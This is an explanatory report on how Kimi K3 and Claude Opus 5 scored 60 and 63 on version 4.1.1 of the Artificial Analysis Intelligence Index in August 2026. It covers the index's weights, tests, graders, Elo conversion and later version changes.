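# Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

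## Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5 and the claim about them

Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 are large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text. They can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the American company Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 eight days later. Anyone with enough hardware can download and run Kimi K3, but Claude Opus 5 is available only through Anthropic or its partners. The testing company Artificial Analysis computes its Intelligence Index as a weighted average of several tests. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, 63, and Kimi K3 was three points behind at 60.

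### The companies

According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 began a line of models with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the later versions K2.5 and K2.6 each in turn took the lead among downloadable models before K3. *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, Moonshot AI's launch post, adds that the world's largest open model had been a Kimi model for nine of the previous twelve months.

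Anthropic develops the Claude models and sells access to them in several classes, including Sonnet, Opus and Fable. Opus 5 was not its strongest model, and Anthropic did not present it as such. On release day, the programmer Simon Willison quoted Anthropic's announcement, which placed Opus 5 close to Claude Fable 5 in intelligence at half the price (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Claude Opus 5*). The same announcement put Opus 5 well behind another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, at turning software flaws into working attacks. Anthropic requires organizations to register before they can use its models most capable of such attacks, and Mythos 5 does not appear among the leaders that Artificial Analysis listed that summer. "Top of the index" therefore refers to the top of the models that were generally available.

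Artificial Analysis tests other companies' models and publishes their scores, prices and speeds. It also works with the developers it measures, and helped Anthropic evaluate Opus 5 before its release. On its methodology page, Artificial Analysis describes the Intelligence Index as a combined measure of performance in knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. It says the index has limitations and may not fit every use, but is a more useful summary than any other metric in existence. The claim about usefulness is the company's opinion of its own product, but the index has become a common way to compare models. Both Willison and DeepLearning.AI used it to compare Opus 5 with other models within days or weeks of its release.

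### Weights, and what it means to publish them

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them. A comparatively short program takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and combines them with the weights in a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions. The result is a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the predictions improve. Anyone who has the file of weights and the program has the model.

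The developer of a proprietary model keeps that file on servers that it or its partners control. Customers send text to the model and receive text back through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program make requests of another. The developer can change the price, refuse a request or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model posts the file for others to download. People who download it can run the model on their own machines, study it, or train it further for purposes the developer never considered, and the developer has no practical way to recall the copies.

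"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source", though people often use the two interchangeably. Open-source software comes with the source code its programmers wrote, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. A file of weights does not contain the training data or the procedure that produced the weights, so someone who downloads it can alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Developers vary widely in how much else they disclose. Artificial Analysis has a separate Openness Index, with a maximum of 18 points, that rates models on what their developers release and explain.

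Open-weight models also differ in their licences. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which is short, very permissive and common in open-source software. Moonshot wrote its own, the Kimi K3 License. It allows commercial use with restrictions, according to *Kimi K3*, Artificial Analysis' page for the model. K3 is still an open-weight model, because the term means that people can obtain the weights, whatever the licence lets them do afterwards.

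K3 can be downloaded, but it is also too large to run on a personal computer. Even at half a byte per parameter, its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than a personal computer's memory. Most people who use K3 therefore do so through an API, as they would with Claude. The developer of a proprietary model decides who can sell access to it, whereas K3's published weights let other companies offer their own APIs. *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de Kimi K3 (Max)*, a Spanish version of Artificial Analysis' model page from October 2026, listed 20 providers selling access to K3.

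### Three dates in July

Moonshot made K3 available on its website and through its API on 16 July, and promised the weights by 27 July. During those eleven days K3 was described as an open-weight model, though its weights were not yet public. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) used the term in its headline but noted further down that developers could not yet inspect, modify or run the model themselves. Reference pages still give different release dates. Artificial Analysis lists 16 July, while the research firm SemiAnalysis lists 27 July, the day the weights came out.

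Some early coverage overstated what Moonshot had written. Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, reported for Fortune that Moonshot claimed K3 performed "competitively" with Claude Fable 5, then the most advanced model widely available. Moonshot used that word about a test in which models had up to 24 hours to speed up small programs that run on graphics chips, but it said in its launch post that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

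K3's first Intelligence Index score, on 17 July, was consistent with the modest version. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave K3 57 points, which put it third, behind the two models Moonshot had named. It judged K3 comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which Anthropic and OpenAI had been selling shortly before. K3 had a larger lead over other open-weight models. GLM-5.2, previously the best of them, had 51 points, and Moonshot's own K2.6 was 13 points below K3.

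A week later, on 24 July, Anthropic released Opus 5. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 61, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 60, GPT-5.6 Sol at 59, Kimi K3 at 57 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 56. Anthropic had described Opus 5 as slightly weaker than Fable 5. The index put it slightly ahead, but Artificial Analysis called the two effectively tied, which suggests that a one-point difference means little. Artificial Analysis ran Opus 5 with a fallback that sends requests to the older Opus 4.8 when they trip Anthropic's safety checks, so the 61 is not strictly a score for Opus 5 alone.

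The launch scores were 57 and 61. Nobody outside Moonshot could download either model on the day Artificial Analysis first published the scores side by side, but K3's weights became available three days later.

### How 57 and 61 became 60 and 63

Both launch scores come from version 4.1 of the index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced on 16 June. On 6 August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced it with version 4.1.1, a patch that kept the same nine tests, updated one of them, and changed the language models that grade the answers on three others. The company reported that most models' scores moved by less than a point and that Opus 5 remained first, now with a score of 63.

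The announcement of the patch gave no new figure for K3. One appeared when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, the next big open-weight release, and Artificial Analysis posted a comparison. Techmeme's *Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with max reasoning scores 60* records that comparison, which put GLM-5.3 at 60, on par with Kimi K3 and below Opus 5 at 63 and Fable 5 at 62. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article from late August that repeats the 60 and the 63, mentions that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman linked to the GLM-5.3 launch page on 17 August. K3 therefore stood at 60 by that day at the latest, while the index was on version 4.1.1, which ran until 4 September.

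| Model | v4.1 (24 July 2026) | v4.1.1 (August to 1 September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | not yet released | 66 (from 1 September) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 63 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 62 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 61 |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | 60 |
| GLM-5.3 | not yet released | 60 |

The full claim is that on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, in August 2026, Kimi K3 scored 60 and Claude Opus 5 scored 63, each at its highest effort level. An effort level is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers. The claim should include it because changing the setting can change a model's score by more than the three points between K3 and Opus 5. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released shortly afterwards, scored from 58 to 66 on the same version depending on the setting, and at its lowest effort it scored below K3 at full effort.

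Rounding alone could explain why K3 appears three points behind Opus 5 in the table instead of four. Artificial Analysis publishes whole numbers in these comparisons, so a score of 57 can stand for anything from 56.5 to just under 57.5, and a steady gap of 3.5 points would fit both columns. Rounding can't account for all of K3's own rise, however. To go from 57 to 60, K3 must have gained more than two points, while most models gained less than one. The largest gain Artificial Analysis reported for the patch was 2.7 points, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. If the patch accounts for all of K3's rise, K3 was among the models it affected most.

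### The other models near the top

In August, Opus 5 was one of four proprietary models within three points of K3. Fable 5 had 62, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 both had 61. It would have been just as accurate to say that K3 was one point behind OpenAI's best model on the index. Opus 5 is the natural comparison only because it was first, a position it did not hold for long.

GLM-5.3 matched K3's score of 60 in mid-August, but Z.ai held back the weights for about two weeks of safety testing because the model had become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws. During that time GLM-5.3 had a score but no public weights, as K3 had in July. Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, three days before its own deadline, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, a review of the release. From then on, K3 and GLM-5.3 shared the top score among open-weight models.

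On 1 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Fable 5.1 at 66, the highest result it had measured, still on version 4.1.1. K3 was now six points behind the best proprietary model, up from three the day before, though nothing about K3 or Opus 5 had changed. OpenAI followed with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*.

A day after that, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the scale with version 4.2, which used harder tests. Fable 5.1 came first and GPT-6 Astra second. Version 4.3 followed within days. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that the two leaders were level at 53 by 9 September, a lower score than the earlier 66 because the version had changed. Opus 5 was third on that version with 51, and Artificial Analysis still ranked GLM-5.3 and K3 as the top open-weight models.

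The scores of 60 and 63 therefore show the gap between the best open-weight model and the best proprietary one for less than four weeks, from 6 August to the end of that month. Opus 5 was not the leader at any point in September.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5, on 22 September. The company's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as level with Fable 5.1 on most work and 40 percent cheaper to run than Opus 5. Moonshot has replaced K3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Artificial Analysis was recommending in place of K3 by late October.

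## How the Intelligence Index produced 60 and 63

In August 2026, the Intelligence Index was a weighted average covering nine tests. It gave Kimi K3 60 points and Claude Opus 5 63. One test, AA-Omniscience, supplies two scores, so each model's result combines ten numbers. The tests are in English and consist mostly of text. Artificial Analysis separately measures how well models handle images, speech and other languages.

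### The formula and the weights

A model gets a score between 0 and 100 on each component. Artificial Analysis multiplies each score by the component's weight and adds up the results:

Index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₀s₁₀

Here, s is the score on a component and w is its weight, and the ten weights add up to 1. Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, has a weight of 0.16. K3 solved 85.0 percent of it, which contributed 0.16 × 85.0 = 13.6 of its 60 points. Each additional point on Terminal-Bench raises the index by 0.16, so a model has to gain 6.25 points on the test to rise by one point on the index.

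Artificial Analysis published the weights with version 4.1 in June and did not change them in the August patch, version 4.1.1. The test sizes and scoring methods come from *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company's methodology page.

| Component | Weight | Material | What decides the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | 20% | office tasks from 44 occupations | language models compare two submissions |
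| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 16% | 89 tasks, three attempts each | automatic tests |
| τ³-Banking | 14% | 97 tasks, five attempts each | final state of the bank's database |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12% | 2,158 questions | a language model checks against an answer key |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 8% | 6,000 questions | a language model checks against an answer key |
| SciCode | 8% | steps of scientific programs | automatic tests |
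| GPQA Diamond | 6% | 198 multiple-choice questions | the letter chosen |
| AA-LCR | 6% | 100 questions on long documents | a language model checks against an answer key |
| CritPt | 6% | 70 physics problems, five attempts each | the test authors' grading server |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 4% | the same 6,000 questions | wrong answers counted against refusals |

When a model attempts a task several times, its score is the average over the attempts, so a task that K3 solves on two of three attempts counts as two thirds of a success. Researchers call this measure pass@1 because it estimates how often a single attempt succeeds.

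Until June, the index weighted its four test categories equally, at 25 percent each. Version 4.1 raised the "agents" category, which contains GDPval-AA and τ³-Banking, to 34 percent. It lowered coding and scientific reasoning to 24 percent each and general knowledge to 18 percent. Artificial Analysis wanted the index to reflect agentic work, in which a model takes many steps with software tools instead of answering one question. That is a judgement about what customers need. Someone who mainly wants reliable facts could reasonably choose different weights, and would get different totals from the same results.

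Because the tests differ so much in size, a single item counts for more in some than in others. Solving one banking task on all five attempts adds 0.14 points to the index. One correct answer in Humanity's Last Exam adds less than 0.006, so a model would need about 26 more correct answers there to make up for one banking task.

### What the tests ask for

GDPval-AA v2 has the largest weight. It is Artificial Analysis' version of GDPval, a set of tasks that OpenAI took from 44 occupations in important parts of the American economy. The model receives an assignment, often with reference files, and must produce finished files such as a spreadsheet or a report.

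A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to carry out work like this. For GDPval-AA that software is Stirrup, an open-source program by Artificial Analysis. Stirrup gives the model the assignment and tools for running commands on an isolated computer, searching the web, opening web pages and, if the model accepts images, viewing them. When the model calls a tool, Stirrup runs it and sends back the result, and the model continues from there for up to 250 turns. If the conversation fills more than 70 percent of the text the model can handle at once, Stirrup has the model summarize it and clears the earlier turns. The model finishes by submitting its files or reporting that it can't do the task.

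Every model works in Stirrup under the same limits, so differences in GDPval-AA scores don't come from one developer having better agent software. The scores also don't measure how a model performs in software its own developer designed for it. Artificial Analysis tests those combinations of model and software in its separate Coding Agent Index, and reported in July that Opus 5 shared first place there when running in Anthropic's Claude Code.

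In τ³-Banking, by the software company Sierra, the model acts as a customer-service agent at a financial company, and another language model plays the customer. The agent has to find the policy that applies among about 700 documents, roughly 195,000 tokens in all, and then make the right changes to the customer's account, sometimes with tools that only the documents mention. The score depends mainly on the state of the company's database at the end, for instance on whether the agent opened a dispute, and the agent gets no credit if the database is wrong. K3 succeeded 46.0 percent of the time.

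The two coding tests are Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SciCode. Terminal-Bench 2.1 covers software engineering, system administration, data processing, model training and security. The model types commands through an agent program called Terminus 2, with up to 250 rounds and at least two hours for each task. Each task has several checks, and the model gets credit only if it passes all of them. In SciCode, the model writes shorter pieces of Python to solve scientific computing problems. The instructions include background notes by scientists, and the model gets credit for each correct step.

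The science category has three tests. Humanity's Last Exam, a project led by the Center for AI Safety, is a large collection of difficult academic questions in mathematics, the humanities and the natural sciences. The questions were chosen partly by trying them on leading models of 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Artificial Analysis uses only the questions without images. GPQA Diamond contains 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25 percent. K3 scored 93.5 percent, which leaves little room for improvement. CritPt has 70 unpublished problems that resemble small research projects in physics, and K3 solved 23.4 percent of them.

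AA-LCR tests whether a model can reason over long documents. Each of its 100 questions comes with about 100,000 tokens of material, such as company reports, legal texts and government consultations. To answer, the model must combine information from several places in that material.

The last test, AA-Omniscience, asks factual questions and allows the model to decline. The accuracy component is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The other component is 100 minus the hallucination rate. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. In July, Artificial Analysis gave K3 an accuracy of 46 percent and a hallucination rate of 51 percent. K3 therefore gave wrong answers to about 28 percent of all questions (51 percent of the 54 percent it missed) and declined or only partly answered the other 26 percent.

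The two components can move the index in opposite directions. Compared with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 improved its accuracy by seven points, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points because it answered more often when it was unsure. The accuracy gain, weighted at 8 percent, added 0.56 points to the index, and the rise in hallucinations, weighted at 4 percent, subtracted 0.56, so the two changes cancelled out. A hospital or a law firm might give the extra mistakes more weight.

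### Who grades the answers

Half of the index, by weight, comes from tests that a computer can grade with little or no judgement: Terminal-Bench, τ³-Banking, SciCode, GPQA Diamond and CritPt.

Another 30 percent comes from Humanity's Last Exam, AA-LCR and AA-Omniscience, whose questions have a known correct answer that can be written in many ways, such as "one half", "0.5" or "50 percent". Artificial Analysis gives a language model the question, the official answer and the candidate's answer, and asks it whether the candidate's answer is correct. For Humanity's Last Exam, this grader is instructed to decide only whether the two answers match, without solving the problem itself or arguing for a different answer. A weak grader can still make mistakes, such as rejecting a correct formula written in an unfamiliar form.

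GDPval-AA, the remaining 20 percent, has no answer key because there is no single correct way to do tasks such as writing a business report. Artificial Analysis instead has language models compare submissions in pairs. Each pair is judged by one model from a panel of three from leading laboratories. The judge receives the assignment, the reference files and both submissions, labelled only A and B in random order, and either picks the one that responds better to the task or declares a tie. Artificial Analysis first matches each model with a wide range of opponents, then concentrates on opponents with similar ratings, because close matches are more informative than lopsided ones.

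### From an Elo rating to index points

The comparisons produce an Elo rating, a kind of score that chess players have long used. Only differences between ratings have a meaning. On the usual Elo scale, if one model's rating is D points higher than another's, its expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

with a tie counting as half a win. Equal ratings mean an even chance. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of the time, and a lead of 200 points about 76 percent.

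Only the differences between ratings matter, so Artificial Analysis has to fix one point on the scale. For version 4.1, it set the performance of human experts at 1000. K3 had a rating of 1668 at launch and Opus 5 had 1861. Taken literally, K3's rating means that the judges would prefer its work to a human expert's about 98 percent of the time. But the judges are language models comparing files, and an employer who had to use the files might choose differently.

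An Elo rating of 1668 can't go straight into an average of scores between 0 and 100. The August version of Artificial Analysis' home page gave the conversion:

converted score = 100 × (Elo − 500) / 2000

A GDPval-AA rating of 500 becomes 0, and a rating of 2500 becomes 100. K3's 1668 becomes 58.4 and Opus 5's 1861 becomes 68.05. GDPval-AA has a weight of 20 percent, so these scores contribute 11.68 and 13.61 points to the index. A lead of 100 Elo points on GDPval-AA adds one point to the index.

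The endpoints of the scale, 500 and 2500, are arbitrary, and they affect how much the test counts toward the index. If the scale had run from 500 to 3500, the 193 Elo points between K3 and Opus 5 would have added about 1.3 points to the index gap instead of 1.9. The conversion also means that an index score is not a percentage of correct answers. A human expert, at 1000 Elo, would get a converted score of only 25.

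A model's Elo rating can also change when the model itself hasn't. Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5 a GDPval-AA rating of 1818 on 16 June and 1760 on 17 July. A week later, its announcement of Opus 5 implied a rating of 1747. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each lost 37 to 38 points from June to July. New models had joined the comparisons in the meantime, and Artificial Analysis recalculates the ratings from all the results each time. If the index followed the latest ratings, Fable 5 would have lost 0.7 index points in five weeks.

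Artificial Analysis avoids this with AA-Briefcase, a test it added to the index in September, by freezing each model's rating when the model is added. It probably treated GDPval-AA the same way. The history of version 4.0 includes a deliberate update of the GDPval-AA ratings in the index "to the latest values", which would have been unnecessary if the index had followed them automatically. Freezing keeps old scores stable, but it also means K3's rating dates from a week before Opus 5's. Fable 5's rating fell by 13 Elo points during that week. If K3's fell as much, the comparison would change by about 0.13 index points, which is too small to matter here.

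### K3 and Opus 5, test by test

The weights and the conversion make it possible to rebuild most of the comparison. K3's figures for GDPval-AA and AA-Omniscience come from its July launch, and its other figures come from the model page that Artificial Analysis updated later. The text of the Opus 5 launch article gives figures for four of the ten components. The row for the other six shows their combined contribution to Opus 5's score, which is its published total of 63 minus the contributions of those four.

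| Component | K3 score | Opus 5 score | K3 points | Opus 5 points | Opus 5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2, converted | 58.4 | 68.05 | 11.68 | 13.61 | 1.93 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 46.9 | 53 | 5.63 | 6.36 | 0.73 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.0 | 89 | 13.60 | 14.24 | 0.64 |
| Non-hallucination | 49 | 50 | 1.96 | 2.00 | 0.04 |
| Other six components | see below | by subtraction | 27.2 | about 26.8 | about −0.4 |
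| Total | | | 60.1 | 63 | about 3 |

K3 earned 27.2 points from the other six components: 6.44 from τ³-Banking (a score of 46.0), 5.61 from GPQA Diamond (93.5), 5.32 from AA-LCR (88.7), 4.76 from SciCode (59.5), 3.68 from accuracy on AA-Omniscience (46) and 1.40 from CritPt (23.4).

K3's rebuilt total of 60.1 agrees with the published 60, which is good evidence that the formula and the figures are right. The agreement is partly luck, because not all the figures are from August. Artificial Analysis regraded AA-LCR in September after correcting 16 answers in its key, and it gave SciCode programs more time to finish, so K3's August scores on those two tests were probably a little different. Raschka (2026), who keeps an online gallery of model designs that includes index scores, warns against rebuilding totals this way. The warning concerns version 5.0 of the index, where frozen Elo ratings and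 rounding can make a rebuilt total differ from the official one. The table is therefore reliable to perhaps half a point, and it is more reliable for large differences than for small ones.

GDPval-AA accounts for 1.93 points, almost two thirds of the gap between 60 and 63. On the remaining 80 percent of the index, Opus 5 was ahead by an average of 1.3 points on a scale of 100. K3 therefore trailed Opus 5 by three points in August mostly because a panel of language models preferred the documents and spreadsheets Opus 5 produced. A difference of 193 Elo points predicts that Opus 5 would win about 75 percent of the comparisons between the two.

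Favouritism by one of the three judges could not easily explain Opus 5's lead of 193 Elo points over K3. The panel, as updated by Artificial Analysis in September, consists of Opus 5 itself, GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with no model from Moonshot AI. The ratings of 1668 and 1861 come from an earlier panel, which may also have included a Claude model. If a Claude judge always chose Opus 5 and the other two judges found the models equally good, Opus 5 would win two thirds of the comparisons, which corresponds to a lead of only 120 points. Artificial Analysis has also checked for such favouritism in its test of legal work, where a GPT, a Grok and a Claude model grade together, and found minimal bias. However, the judges might all prefer a certain style of document, and neither the calculation nor the legal test rules that out.

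Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench together add 1.4 points to Opus 5's lead. Humanity's Last Exam accounts for 0.73 of those points, but that figure is uncertain because Opus 5's score of 53 comes from the old grader and K3's 46.9 probably comes from the new one. If the new grader would also raise Opus 5's score, the true contribution is larger. The difference in hallucination rate, 51 percent against 50, has almost no effect on the index scores.

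Opus 5 leads by 3.3 points on these four components combined, slightly more than the three-point gap between the published totals. K3 must therefore have been about level with Opus 5 on the other six combined, which make up 48 percent of the index. Allowing for rounding in the totals, K3 led on those six by at most 1.3 points, or Opus 5 by at most 0.7. Opus 5 could still have been well ahead on one of them and well behind on another.

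K3 got close to Opus 5 partly by improving on GDPval-AA, the test with the largest weight in the index. Its rating was 478 Elo points higher than the 1190 of its predecessor, Kimi K2.6. That gain is worth 4.8 index points, more than a third of the 13 points between the two Kimi models in July. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose from 33 to 46 percent, which added one more point, but a higher hallucination rate took half of it back. GDPval-AA gave K3 its largest measurable gain, but it is also the test where K3 still lost the most ground to Opus 5.

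### The new graders of 6 August

Version 4.1.1 made two changes to how Artificial Analysis graded existing tests. The scores were 57 and 61 in July, before the patch, and 60 and 63 in August, after it.

In one change, Artificial Analysis made OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna the grader for three tests because its verdicts agreed closely with those of human graders. Luna replaced an August 2024 version of GPT-4o on Humanity's Last Exam, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B on AA-LCR, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview on AA-Omniscience. That version of GPT-4o was two years old by then and had been grading answers from far stronger models.

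The other change was a newer version of τ³-Banking from Sierra. The old grading program sometimes marked models wrong when they had recovered from a problem in a conversation. The new one fixed those grading errors.

Artificial Analysis attributed the general rise in scores to more robust grading, but published no specific explanation for Opus 5 or K3. Both gained more than most models. K3 rose by more than two points, and Opus 5 rose by more than one, however its scores were rounded. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also rose by two points in the rounded figures, so the top models seem to have gained more than the rest.

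The changes affected four tests with a combined weight of 44 percent. For K3's total to rise by more than two points, its average score on those tests had to rise by more than 4.5 points. If the whole increase had come from τ³-Banking, K3's score on that test would have risen by more than 14 points. No model, including K3, gained more than 2.7 points from the patch.

Better grading could help strong models most because they have more correct answers that a grader can wrongly reject. If a grader wrongly rejects one correct answer in ten, a model that answers half the questions correctly loses five points, while a model that answers a tenth of them correctly loses one. A better grader would restore those points. The correction to τ³-Banking would also favor strong models, since only a model capable of recovering from a problem could have lost points to the old error. This would explain why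 four leading models gained more than a point while most models did not, but it remains a guess because Artificial Analysis has not published the changes test by test.

### How precise the two scores are

Because both scores are rounded, the true difference between the two totals could be anything from two to four points.

Chance also affects the scores, because a language model usually generates text partly at random and can solve a task on one run but fail it on the next. Artificial Analysis calculates 95 percent confidence intervals for its Elo ratings, but its methodology page has no margin of error for the index as a whole.

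Treating each attempt as the toss of a weighted coin gives a rough estimate of the random variation in scores on the tests whose size is known. K3 succeeded on 85 percent of its 267 attempts at Terminal-Bench, a result that would typically vary by about 2.2 percentage points, or 0.35 points on the index. The 485 attempts on τ³-Banking give a typical variation of about 0.32 index points. Combining these with estimates for the other tests, except GDPval-AA and SciCode, gives about 0.56 points for one model. This assumes one attempt per question where the number of repeats is unknown. The 95 percent range for the difference between two models is then about 1.5 points in either direction.

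The estimate overstates the random error on those tests because it treats every task as equally likely to be solved, and a task that a model always solves or always fails adds no variation. But the estimate also leaves out 28 percent of the index, including GDPval-AA, where most of the gap arises and where an error of 100 Elo points would move a total by one point. Opus 5's lead of two to four points over K3 is probably larger than chance would produce, while the one-point gap between Opus 5 and Fable 5 could easily be due to chance.

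The estimate covers only the variation from rerunning the same models on the same tests. A different selection of tasks could shift the totals by more, especially in a test as small as Terminal-Bench, where one task solved on all three attempts is worth 0.18 index points.

### Effort levels and the fallback model

Both headline scores are for the highest effort level, max. On GDPval-AA, Opus 5's ratings spanned 407 Elo points across its five effort levels, and the highest level used about eight times as many tokens as the lowest. On this test alone, that 407-point difference corresponds to 4.1 points on the index. Opus 5's lowest rating was about 1454, more than 200 points below K3's rating at max.

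Complete figures for the whole index at each effort level exist only for a later version, 4.3.2, which had different tests and was in use in September and October. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3* lists them. The figures are lower than in August because the tests were harder.

| Effort level | Claude Opus 5, v4.3.2 | Kimi K3, v4.3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| max | 51 | 44 |
| xhigh | 50 | no such level |
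| high | 48 | no such level |
| medium | 45 | no such level |
| low | 39 | 34 |

Opus 5 scored 12 points lower at low effort than at max, and K3 scored 10 points lower. K3 at max effort scored one point below Opus 5 at medium effort and five points above Opus 5 at low effort. Someone who runs Opus 5 at a lower setting to save time or money is not using the configuration that scored 63 in August. The same applies to K3, which offers only low and max effort.

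The score for Opus 5 may also include some work by Opus 4.8, because Artificial Analysis left the safety fallback on. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a DeepLearning.AI article about the release, requests for offensive hacking, such as writing a program that exploits a security flaw, trigger the fallback. Requests to search code for flaws don't trigger it, and neither do questions about biology and chemistry, although those questions do in Fable 5.

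The fallback could therefore have affected few parts of the index. The science tests contain plenty of biology and chemistry, but Opus 5 answers those questions itself. Terminal-Bench is the most likely place for an effect, because some of its 89 tasks concern security. Artificial Analysis did not report how many tasks Opus 4.8 handled. If it handled five and failed them all, and Opus 5 would have solved them, the fallback lowered Opus 5's score by 0.9 index points. If Opus 4.8 solved some that Opus 5 would otherwise have refused, the fallback raised the score. In either case, 63 is the score of the service that Anthropic's customers could buy, including its safety system.

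## How the gap changed when the tests changed

Artificial Analysis replaced the index three times between 4 September and 27 October 2026. The scores of K3 and Opus 5 fell, and the gap between them grew from three points to seven.

| Index version | In force from | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4.1 | 16 June 2026 | 57 | 61 | 4 |
| v4.1.1 | 6 August | 60 | 63 | 3 |
| v4.2 | 4 September | about 50 | about 55 | about 5 |
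| v4.3 | 7 September | 44 | 51 | 7 |
| v5 | 27 October | no score at max effort | 44 | unknown |

The figures for v4.2, which lasted three days, are estimates. Because v4.3 replaced only two of v4.2's tests, Opus 5's v4.2 score can be worked out from its v4.3 score of 51. Opus 5 scored 89 percent on the Terminal-Bench edition in v4.2 and 49 percent on the harder edition in v4.3, which lowered its total by four points because the test has a weight of 10 percent. The other replacement affected a test with a weight of 5 percent and probably changed the total by less than a point. K3's known test scores add up to 48.9 points under the v4.2 weights, not counting a new test called GDP.pdf. The third-best model on GDP.pdf scored 26 percent, so that test probably added no more than 2.6 points to K3's total. K3's estimate is rougher than Opus 5's because Artificial Analysis also readjusted its Elo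 scales in September.

Neither model got worse. K3's weights are a fixed file, so a copy downloaded in July gives the same answers in October. Opus 5 lost 40 percentage points on Terminal-Bench because Artificial Analysis gave it different tasks. The change to v4.0 in January had also lowered the top scores, from 73 to about 50, VentureBeat reported. The Substack newsletter datamager compares this with the SAT, the American university entrance exam, which gets new questions every year. The SAT's publishers adjust scores for the difficulty of each edition, so a harder edition doesn't lower anyone's result. The Intelligence Index has no such adjustment, so the same model can score 63 on v4.1.1 and 44 on v5.

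By late November, Artificial Analysis had marked both models as superseded. Its page for Opus 5 listed a score of 44 at max effort on v5.0.1, a small November patch. Its page for K3 listed only a low-effort score of 17. Comparing these scores would overstate the gap, since K3 had scored ten points lower at low effort on v4.3. GLM-5.3, which had tied with K3 in August and scored 32 on v5, is a better guide to what K3 might score at full effort. If K3 would also score about 32, the gap between K3 and Opus 5 has grown from three points to about 12.

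### What each version changed

The table shows each test's weight in percent. A test counts as private if its developers withhold the questions or the answers, so that nobody can train a model on them.

| Test | Private | v4.2 | v4.3 | v5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | yes | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| AA-Omniscience | yes | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| CritPt | yes | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| AutomationBench-AA | yes | – | 5 | 5 |
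| FrontierCode 2.0 | yes | – | – | 15 |
| Terminal-Bench | no | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | no | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| GDP.pdf | no | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| GDPval-AA | no | 10 | 10 | – |
| SciCode | no | 10 | 10 | – |
| AA-LCR | no | 5 | 5 | – |
| τ³-Banking | no | 5 | – | – |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | no | – | – | 15 |
| **Private share** | | **40** | **45** | **60** |

In August, private tests had made up 18 percent of the index, through AA-Omniscience and CritPt. Artificial Analysis said that v4.2 doubled that share to 40 percent, evidently rounding the earlier figure to 20. The company said it made the change because private tests make the index harder for developers to game, and because some of the old tests were saturated, meaning the best models scored too high for the tests to separate them. It removed GPQA Diamond, on which K3 had scored 93.5 percent, because of saturation. The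 company had held back updates during the summer's big launches to keep the scores stable, then decided that it could not wait for v5.

Version 4.2 added two tests that resemble office work. AA-Briefcase is Artificial Analysis' own test of long business projects. GDP.pdf, by the data company Surge AI, has 100 tasks based on 4,592 pages of professional documents. Experts wrote 1,275 criteria, and a model gets credit for a task only if its answer meets every criterion for that task. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 33.2 percent. To make room for the new tests, Artificial Analysis cut the weight of GDPval-AA from 20 percent to 10 and that of τ³-Banking from 14 to 5.

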